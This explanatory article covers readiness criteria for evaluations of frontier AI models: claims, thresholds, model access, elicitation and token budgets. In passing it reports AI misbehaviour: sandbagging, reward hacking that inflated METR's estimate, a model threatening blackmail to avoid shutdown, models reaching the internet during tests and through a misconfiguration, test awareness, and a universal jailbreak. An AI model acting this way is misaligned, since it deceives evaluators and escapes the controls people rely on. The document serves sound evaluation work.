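# Readiness criteria and checklist scoring for dangerous-capability and safety evaluations of AI models

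## What readiness for evaluation means

Developers of large AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and use the results to decide how to train, safeguard and release it. Readiness criteria are the conditions a test must meet before its result should inform those decisions. They help a team decide whether to run a planned test now and believe the result, or to fix something first.

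The tests fall into two groups. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or attacking computer networks. A *safety evaluation* tests how a model tends to behave, or how well the filters, monitors and other safeguards around it hold. This division roughly follows Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* separates what a model is able to do from its propensity to do harm, and calls tests of propensity "alignment evaluations". The difference matters for readiness because a capability test is invalid if the model hides its skill, while a safety test is invalid if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

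An evaluation has *readiness* if running it now would be safe and would support the claim its authors want to make. A *criterion* is one checkable condition of readiness. A *gate* is a criterion that the evaluation must meet whatever its score on the others. For example, excellent paperwork can't make up for a leaky test environment. A *scorecard* is a checklist whose items earn points towards a total or a grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies one to a related subject, developers' safety policies. One item, outside vetting of test protocols, has a weight of 15%, and one developer scored 25% on it for having some process for outside input without making it compulsory. An *open principle* is a broad aim, such as "test under strong elicitation", that evaluators must use judgement to apply. People in the field disagree about whether scorecards or open principles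 serve evaluators better.

### Readiness to be evaluated and readiness to be released

The decision to release a model is separate from readiness for evaluation. Developers compare test results with *thresholds*, levels of capability or risk at which they have said they will act. Before OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini in 2025, an internal group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI published that finding in its *model report* (often called a system card), the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. Such a judgement depends on sound test results, and readiness for evaluation concerns the earlier step of getting them.

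Shevlane and colleagues kept evaluation separate from the "deployment risk assessment", which uses evaluation results to review whether the model is safe to deploy and with what guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a similar order among its member firms, which assess capabilities first and then mitigations. The word "readiness" can still be confusing, because *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses it for an AI agent's fitness for production. Its index closely resembles a checklist for evaluations, with readiness dimensions, a gate, hard block rules and readiness bands.

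Readiness for evaluation is separate from readiness for release. If a model is ready for evaluation and proves far too dangerous to release, the evaluation has still succeeded, while a harmless model may not be ready because no test is good enough to show that it is harmless. The two decisions also come at different times. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises giving outsiders only the final checkpoint (the last saved version of a model) shortly before launch, since some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is moving into the business of embedded evaluation, but Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended testing throughout development, partly because the end product, after safety training, reveals little about the underlying model.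 On either account, someone has to judge readiness several times, often when no release is imminent.

### The four things that can be unready

An evaluation can fall short in its claim, in the model as tested, in the tests themselves or in the environment.

The claim needs a decision rule alongside it, stating in advance what people would do in response to each possible result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that a model can plausibly produce some capability, that safeguards resist some attack, and that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Each needs its own setup, so a team that has not chosen its claim cannot know whether its setup is right. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises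 related advice from France's evaluation institute for evaluators with few resources. They should first work out who will use the result, for which decision, and which findings would change the next step. Without a hypothesis, evaluators can mistake almost any striking transcript for a finding. Many tests for "scheming", meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers do not share, lack hypotheses and control conditions, according to a UK AISI report described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

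An evaluation tests a particular setup of a model, which the model's name and version number do not fully describe. Evaluators run the model in a *harness*, software that gives it tools, memory, retries and a working loop during the test. They also use *elicitation*, which means drawing out what the model can do through prompts, tools, training or more computing time. Sometimes they ask for a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to comply with requests, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a provider may still run the model at reduced numerical precision or with a faulty configuration, and that the damage is hard to see from total scores alone. It recommends running a small exploratory set first, comparing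 the scores with those the developer has published, and investigating any large gap.

The central property of a test is *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, explained in a 2025 call for proposals that high scores should correspond to high real-world performance and low scores to poor performance. Models can break this correspondence by *sandbagging*, which is deliberately underperforming on a test, or by *reward hacking*, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring without doing the intended work. Reward hacking can have a large effect on results. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours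 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.

The environment is where the model acts during the test, so an unready one can lead to harm before anyone has drawn a conclusion from the results. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during other organisations' cyber evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues had foreseen this general problem in 2023, including the extreme case in which a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself ends with the model doing so.

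### Why the two errors differ in cost

An unready evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe (a false reassurance) or a safe model look dangerous (a false alarm). A false reassurance may lead the developer to release the dangerous model. A false alarm delays the release of a safe model, but the developer can usually correct the mistake by testing again.

Release decisions have been prone to the first error. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, companies for some years justified releases by arguing that a model unable to do dangerous things must be safe, with low benchmark scores as the implicit evidence. But a weak test also produces low scores. Shevlane and colleagues listed this among the limits of evaluations, warning that too much faith in them could lead developers to deploy risky models under a false sense of security.

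How much a clean result should reassure depends on the test's *sensitivity*, the probability that it detects a dangerous capability that is present. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the capability, let s be the sensitivity, and assume for simplicity that the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result the remaining chance is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

As an invented example, suppose p, the chance that the model is dangerous, is 20% before testing. A clean result lowers it to about 11% if the test's sensitivity is 50%, and to about 2.4% if the sensitivity is 90%. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and that delaying a dangerous one does no harm. Delay is then the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 101, so neither clean result would justify release,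 and the test would need a sensitivity above 96%. If the ratio of harms were 5, a clean result from even the 50% test would justify release. Much of the disagreement about how demanding readiness criteria should be is about this ratio, and estimating it means judging harms that mostly have not happened.

Besides causing delay, false alarms and overstated results plausibly make later warnings easier to dismiss, including correct ones. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown. According to Transformer, most coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had built the scenario to produce that outcome and had tried repeatedly to get it. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead on AI, later cited the UK AISI critique as evidence that evaluators design such tests to grab headlines.

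Defects in a capability test can bias the score in either direction. Refusals, broken tasks, sandbagging and a degraded copy of the model lower it, so they tend to give false reassurance. Reward hacking raises it, and so does contamination, which means that the answers were in the training data or the model can look them up. METR's first figure of 13 hours would have passed a list of criteria written only to prevent underestimates. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a strong performance would be compelling evidence of a capability for serious harm, so that evaluators could rule a risk in as well as out.

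### Where the criteria come from

Other fields faced this problem decades earlier. NASA began to develop technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the modern scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked in actual operation. The scale grades a technology's maturity, so it is closer to readiness for release than to readiness for evaluation. The test-readiness review, a standard step in NASA and American defence projects, is a closer match. Before a test begins, reviewers check that the article under test, the facility, the staff and the procedures are in order. Evaluability assessment, which Joseph Wholey and colleagues at the Urban Institute developed in the 1970s for government programmes, also covers the claim being tested and how the findings will be used. The assessor checks whether a programme has clear and plausible goals,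 whether evaluators can get the data, and whether managers have said what they would do with the findings. If not, the programme needs to be fixed first, because evaluating it would waste money.

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues published an early table of criteria for AI model evaluations. A portfolio of evaluations should cover as many plausible threats as possible, reveal latent capabilities, span a wide range of difficulty, and examine models both with and without added tools. Ultimately, it should be able to rule out that a model is only pretending to be safe, and running it should not create unacceptable risk. The table sets no pass marks for these criteria. The paper's most checkable suggestion, made outside the table, was that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before release. Practice lagged well behind these criteria. In March 2024, *Nobody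 Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024) reported that governments and companies were relying on tests that were "far from ready".

The criteria became more specific in 2025. Open Philanthropy named five that a new benchmark would have to meet to receive its funding: relevance to a global catastrophe, a focus on agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision), construct validity, difficulty, and sound scientific practice. Some of these are almost specific enough for a reviewer to tick off. Sufficient difficulty, for instance, would probably mean tasks that take world-class experts days or more. But these are criteria for building a test, and a good test can still be run on the wrong copy of a model in a leaky environment. Also in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described its members' practices for outside assessments, and the STREAM standard set out what model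 reports should disclose about their tests.

Guidance on running evaluations followed in 2026. NIST, the American standards agency, sought comments until the end of March on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". OpenAI published its playbook in May. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members come from nine countries and the European Union, issued its first best-practice document. It recommends preregistration, which is about the closest the official guidance comes to a readiness review. The team documents, reviews and approves its experiments before it starts to set up the model for testing.

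Evaluators have also set conditions for their own work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions". Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model, reduced the scope of its work, and received four. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, but missing the criterion did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes similar cases, in which evaluators get days instead of weeks, often through a single rate-limited connection that they share with other testers.

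No single agreed readiness checklist appears to exist, and the criteria are scattered over these documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limits its guidance to automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of propensity, and studies of how much a model helps a human do harm, which are many of the evaluations that matter most for severe risks. UK AISI reports that the Network will give agents particular attention next. For AI systems in general, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found many resources for evaluation but few that cover the whole process or come with evidence that they work.

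Some of this variation is deliberate. NIST proposed that its planned general standard for AI testing avoid prescribing methods in detail because the methods are changing so fast. In August 2026, ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, announced a NIST draft that offers organisations a four-stage way to build their own assessments instead of one-size-fits-all tests. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, a common checklist for that kind of safety evaluation would fail at the first item, because that item is a claim that can be checked.

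## Stating the claim, the threshold and the date

An evaluation team begins with the decision its result will inform, because a team that begins with a convenient benchmark tends to end up with whatever claim that benchmark can support. If a developer has to decide whether it can keep training a model under its current security, for example, the team writes the claim that would settle the question, describes the steps by which the model could cause harm, and picks tasks that stand in for those steps. It then sets the score that would count as crossing the threshold, and records all of this before anyone runs the model.

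The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes the early steps in more detail. Evaluators first decide why they are testing, for instance to compare models or to assess the risk of cyber misuse. Next they define the *measurement construct*, the specific ability they want to measure, and list what it excludes. If the ability has several parts, they keep the parts from confounding one another, usually by measuring each separately. They also explain why the tasks fit the definition, and decide whether the test should predict a real-world outcome or only measure an abstract skill. Finally they look for a baseline, since a score of 10% may be strong or weak depending on how people do on the same tasks. These steps apply equally well to the kinds of test the guidance doesn't cover.

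### Three kinds of claim

The three kinds of claim in the May 2026 playbook from OpenAI call for different setups.

- **Capability under strong elicitation:** evaluators try for the system's best performance, with the tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- **Safeguard robustness:** evaluators choose a kind of attacker and attack as that attacker would, with a stated budget.
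- **Controlled comparison:** evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and fix the harness or a small set of harnesses in advance.

Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports another. Suppose model A solves 40% of the tasks and model B solves 25% in a shared harness. The comparison is fair, but it does not show the limit of B's ability, because B might reach 50% in a harness that suits it better. Tuning a separate setup for each model gives better evidence of each model's limit, but the difference in scores may then come from the setups.

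Capability and safeguards are just as easy to confuse. Evaluators often switch safeguards off to measure capability, so the result doesn't show how well those safeguards would hold. If the safeguards stay on and block every request, the test doesn't show what the model could do without them. Safeguard results also depend on the strength of the attack. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak (a single attack pattern that works across many requests) and built a custom harness that kept the pattern going from turn to turn. Resistance to ordinary prompts would not have shown that the safeguards could resist this attack. OpenAI also warns of the opposite mistake, which is to give testers a bigger budget than any real attacker would have and so overstate the danger.

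It is much harder to show that a model cannot do a task than that it can. One genuine success shows that it can, while any number of failures shows only that it did not do the task with the effort applied. Decisions to release a model or continue training it usually rest on the claim that it cannot do a particular task.

The playbook leaves out claims about propensity, such as whether a model would deceive its developers. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), gives an example of how to state them. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning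 behind it would be detectable. Each needs different evidence. Test scores alone can't establish the claim about training, for which Apollo will get training data and records of interventions. A clean history of internal use is weak evidence about a model that later gets wider access.

### Stating the assumptions

Even a well-written claim depends on assumptions the test does not check. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should list these assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. It names three for a model that already exists. First, the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm. Second, a model that fails the *proxy task*, the safe stand-in used in the test, could not do the dangerous task either. This holds only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the proxy task, so the inference fails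 if there is an unanticipated way to do the dangerous task without that ability. Third, the evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

Claims about future models need seven assumptions. Three repeat the ones above for future threats and for *precursor capabilities*, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. The other four are that:

- the precursors really do have to come first;
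- the gap in training compute between precursor and danger is wide enough for tests to catch the warning;
- evaluators are tracking everything that raises capability, including data and algorithms;
- their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the assumptions about misuse of existing models. Evaluators need only match what malicious people could do, and they can have advantages over those people, such as fine-tuning the model or using a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions about a model acting on its own, which might sandbag or find routes that no human has considered.

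They argue that regulators should stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Since they also believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, this rule would probably stop much frontier development whatever the tests found. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets a more flexible standard, under which the evidence required depends on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. Assessors would not always have to exclude every rival explanation before acting. This standard seems easier to apply, but it also makes it easier for assessors to justify the answer they want.

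Neither standard works if teams fill in the list as a formality, and the 2026 paper warns that a completed documentation checklist cannot connect evidence to a claim. A better entry than "Elicitation was adequate" would name the methods the team tried, the ones it skipped, and the finding that would show the assumption to be false.

### A worked example: from a cyber threat to a score

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Even with this threshold written down, evaluators can't test for the second capability until "sophisticated", "well-protected" and "little" are defined.

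The first step is to identify the decision the test will inform. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. The test therefore informs the decision on whether work on the model can continue under current controls. The claim might be that the model, with the tools and budget of a serious criminal group, cannot complete such an attack alone.

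To cause harm, the model must get into an organisation's network, extend its access, and reach something valuable before defenders stop it. Evaluators can test this on a *cyber range*, a simulated network that they control, instead of on a real organisation. An undefended range is easier than a real target, so failure there under strong elicitation is good evidence that the model could not beat a well-protected organisation, although success does not prove that it could.

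The team must then choose a success rate. A 50% rate is a natural choice for comparing models, but it is too high here because an attacker can try again. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $2,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, the expected cost of a success is $40,000, which many criminal groups could afford. OpenAI recommends considering cost per success for this reason. Failed attempts on a real target may alert its defenders, so a team could justify a rate higher than 5% if it makes that argument before seeing the results.

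Suppose it settles on 5% per attempt. If the model fails all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, five times the threshold. The team needs 59 straight failures to bring that upper bound below 5%. Even 59 is optimistic, because real attempts are not fully independent and one range does not represent every network.

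Under one possible decision rule, the team treats the model as below the threshold if it finds no successes in 59 attempts and no sign of refusals, faults or sandbagging. If there is any confirmed success, the team cannot support the "cannot" claim, so the developer applies the stricter controls while testing continues. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who would benefit from running a weak test if an unclear result counted as a pass.

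OpenAI took the burden of proof on itself in August 2026, when preliminary test results for its unreleased Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements before it made a final determination. By November OpenAI had determined that two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, met the threshold, according to the model report that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The numbers in the decision rule above are invented, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. A developer could also choose a score that no current model would reach, so outsiders need to see both the score and the reasoning behind it.

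### Recording the plan before the run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistering a draft report of the results as well as the plan for the experiments. Drafting the report first makes the team decide what it would conclude from each possible outcome before it knows the results.

Small choices in scoring can move a result across a threshold. Evaluators may report the average success rate, or they may count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. If each independent attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so the same model can score 10% or 65% on the same tasks. Either figure can be right, depending on whether the threat involves one attempt or many, but a team that picks the measure after seeing the results can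 pick the one that supports the conclusion it prefers.

Preregistration is hard to combine with elicitation, because elicitation works by trial and error. The Network expects evaluators to adjust prompts, and sometimes scoring rubrics, as they learn how a model behaves. The plan can still set in advance the claim, the threshold, the method of adding up scores and the action that follows each result. Evaluators can adjust prompts on one set of tasks, keep a separate set for the final score, and log each change with its reason. If they find alarming behaviour that the plan does not cover, they should report it, but as an exploratory finding that needs its own test.

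### Deciding when to test

A plan also needs a date, or an event that sets one. Developers' early safety policies relied mainly on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, set the trigger at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month trigger, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a large new training run. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic also used a jump in scores on quick automated tests as a reason to run the full, more demanding ones. Quick tests can run often, but they don't cover every ability, and they stop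 being useful once models get nearly everything right.

The interval between tests has to fit inside a safety margin. Let g be the factor by which compute grows between tests, and h the factor by which it grows while the team runs a test and analyses the result. Let B be the ratio between the compute at which a dangerous ability appears and the compute at which its warning sign appears. In the worst case the warning sign appears just after a test, so the team misses it until the next one. To finish the analysis in time, it needs

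B > g × h.

If the developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute and the margin is six, compute can grow by up to half during the analysis. If it doubles in that time, the warning comes too late. To avoid this, the developer can test more often, or pause training during the test so that h is 1. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no method for predicting how large B is, or whether there is a gap at all, since the warning sign and the danger may appear together. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying a schedule that is clearly too slow than for showing that a schedule is safe.

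In 2026 OpenAI moved towards testing throughout development. In August it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it gathered evidence from smaller runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The guidelines include preset limits on test awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested), and exceeding them would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

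OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) followed on 18 November with the three-stage review. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment the model becomes available more broadly. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review to advance. The evidence OpenAI looks for changes between stages. During research it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. Later it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on system-level controls. A senior safety group "may" review the determinations, which leaves OpenAI some discretion.

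### Testing an unfinished model or the final one

One reason to test early is that harm can occur before release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), reports that in September 2026 a model still in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A test just before launch would have come too late to prevent that. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said that the outside tests for scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) were completed before such deployment. Late tests also come under the most pressure from launch dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates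 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, though the company's head of preparedness credited automation with striking "a good balance".

The case for late testing is that evaluators can test the model people will use. Further training may add abilities or change behaviour after an earlier test, and evaluators cannot test safeguards that don't exist yet. However, the final model can be harder to test because its safety training may hide what it can do. Models' awareness of being tested may also keep growing from one generation to the next. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a newer model may easily recognise that an environment is artificial even if it seemed realistic to its predecessor.

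A dangerous capability found halfway through training will probably still be there at the end unless someone removes it, whereas a clean result covers only the checkpoint the team tested. It therefore makes sense to do most of the search for dangerous capabilities before internal deployment, when the developer can still act on a warning, and most of the safeguard testing at the end. The developer still needs to repeat the main capability tests on the final model, because earlier clean results don't cover it. For the same reason, the preregistered claim should name the checkpoint and state when the result expires, for example after a fourfold rise in compute, after six months, or as soon as the model gets a powerful new tool.

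## Checking the model version, the access and the elicitation

Once a team has a claim and a threshold, it has to make sure the model gets a fair chance to reach that threshold. Most faults at this step lower the score. The developer may supply an unsuitable copy of the model, a filter may block its answers, or the run may end before the model has finished. Each of these looks the same as a lack of ability in the results, so the team checks for them before it accepts a low score.

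### The snapshot and the release

Outside evaluators often test a version of the model that won't be released. OpenAI has given them early checkpoints before launch since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Longer tests can make the mismatch worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change considerably during a test of 20 business days, and that the version evaluators have may end up too different from the one released. An evaluator who asks for a month of access should therefore also ask for a short retest at the end.

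For the second look, the team can run the same fixed sample of tasks on both copies. If each copy solves about half of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a change smaller than 14 points. Comparing the copies task by task, with several attempts at each, reduces this noise.

Two products can also share one set of weights. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats safety results for the standard version as strong proxies for Pro, with separate tests where OpenAI judged that the setting could change the risk. That seems reasonable for many tests of refusals. In a capability test, though, extra computing power can raise scores, so the standard version's result is at best a lower bound on Pro's score. The system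 card also compares GPT-5.5 with the latest versions of older models, whose scores may differ slightly from those at launch. A useful record therefore identifies the exact weights, date, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and reasoning setting.

### Versions without refusals or filters

Developers train a model to refuse some requests and add classifiers, separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Either layer can hide what the model can do, so evaluators need to ask about both. Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, and active filters will still block answers from a helpful-only model.

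OpenAI gave a helpful-only model to a panel of experts before it launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts tried biological scenarios of their own from start to finish and scored how useful the guidance would be to someone like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI has also given outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions with and without safeguards. By default, however, it provides models meant for the public and gives deeper access only when an evaluation needs it. An evaluator with a written claim can explain why the evaluation needs deeper access.

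A helpful-only version may differ from the released model in more than its refusals, because the training that removes them could also change its ability. Evaluators can check for this by running both versions on harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the helpful-only version does clearly worse on those tasks, a low score on the dangerous ones is suspect.

If no such version exists, evaluators can fine-tune the refusals away, look for a jailbreak, or rewrite the tasks to require the same skill for a harmless purpose. Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It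 changed the final process after their comments. Such reviewers can find mistakes, but they still depend on the developer's own runs.

### What each level of access lets outsiders conclude

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make it more concrete, with each level adding to the one before.

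| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What outsiders can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; several checkpoints; a helpful-only version; filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance, and whether the model has obvious vulnerabilities |
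| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data; control of sampling; the probabilities of output tokens; the filters' responses | Inference settings and detailed methods of internal tests; at least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of capability, and how safeguards stand up to targeted attacks |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom objective; full access to filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate of the upper limit, and of hidden behaviour |

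The access level matters mainly when an evaluation finds no problem, because eliciting a behavior at AL1 is as good evidence as eliciting it at AL3. Failing to elicit it at AL1 is weaker evidence, since prompting alone can test only a tiny fraction of possible requests and the result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator thought of.

With AL2, evaluators can fine-tune the model, which can bring out skills that prompts miss, and see its output probabilities, which give more precise estimates. An evaluator who asks a question 100 times and gets the dangerous answer 30 times has an estimate of 30% with a standard error of about 4.6 points. The probabilities give the figure directly, at least for short answers. With AL3, evaluators can examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, for signs of deception or of a skill that it does not display. The evidence for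 this comes mostly from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

They put helpful-only models at the lowest level because the Code already calls for access to the least restricted versions for monitoring after release, and they infer that the same should apply to full risk assessments. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is less time than AL1 requires. Extra access of one kind does little to make up for limits elsewhere. Output probabilities can save some time because they reduce the number of samples needed, but a complete description of the training data won't reveal a hidden backdoor to someone who can only send prompts.

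Sources already differ on what each access level includes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, adopts the three levels from Charnock and colleagues. But its table of access types puts system prompts and raw reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1, and lists the model's weights under AL3, which the original does not. A statement that evaluators had "AL1 access" is therefore ambiguous, and a model report should list the items they received.

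### Whether the model runs at full quality

Even the right weights can perform badly if the company or evaluator running them sets them up wrongly. *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists several causes, including reduced numerical precision, bugs in the software that runs the model, the wrong template for formatting conversations, and a provider that offers a smaller context window (the material a model can consider at once). The risk is highest when evaluators host the model themselves, though commercial providers also differ.

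The Network's check against published scores will catch a model that produces nonsense, but the suggested exploratory set of two to five items is too small to catch moderate damage. Suppose an undamaged model solves 80% of items and a damaged copy solves 60%. On five items, the undamaged model will solve three or fewer about 26% of the time, and the damaged one will solve four or more about 34% of the time. On 400 items, the standard error of each score falls to about 2 points, so a 20-point gap is obvious.

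A large public benchmark is therefore a better check on serving, even if it is unrelated to the dangerous capability. An unreleased model has no published scores, so the developer has to supply scores for comparison. The comparison should also include some long tasks, because a shortened context window may not affect performance on short questions but may prevent the model from completing an attack that takes hundreds of steps.

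### The harness, the tools and the budget

Elicitation can make as much difference as a new generation of model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which gains from elicitation were comparable to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. Elicitation methods include improving prompts and tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another's work.

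On long tasks, results depend heavily on how the harness handles memory. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used *compaction*, which condenses earlier work so that the important parts still fit in the context window. Testing without it would have understated the model's ability. OpenAI now asks outside capability evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, as a common minimum. This is sensible because ordinary users already have Codex, though skilled attackers may build a better harness.

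The budget is the easiest limit to overlook, because every run has to stop somewhere. Evaluators usually measure it in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. That was the largest gain in the comparison, so it isn't suitable as a general correction factor. For readiness, it matters more that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, which means that even that budget was too small to show the models' limit.

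UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a related study with Irregular, a firm that specialises in cyber evaluations. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, and both harnesses condensed earlier work. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. Roughly, each doubling of the budget added the same amount to the success rate:

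success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens per attempt),

where b is the gain per doubling. The samples were large enough to show this pattern but too small to fix exact success rates, and AISI could not fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. Frontier developers can easily afford this, but it could strain a small nonprofit's budget. Long runs are also hard to fit into a week of access.

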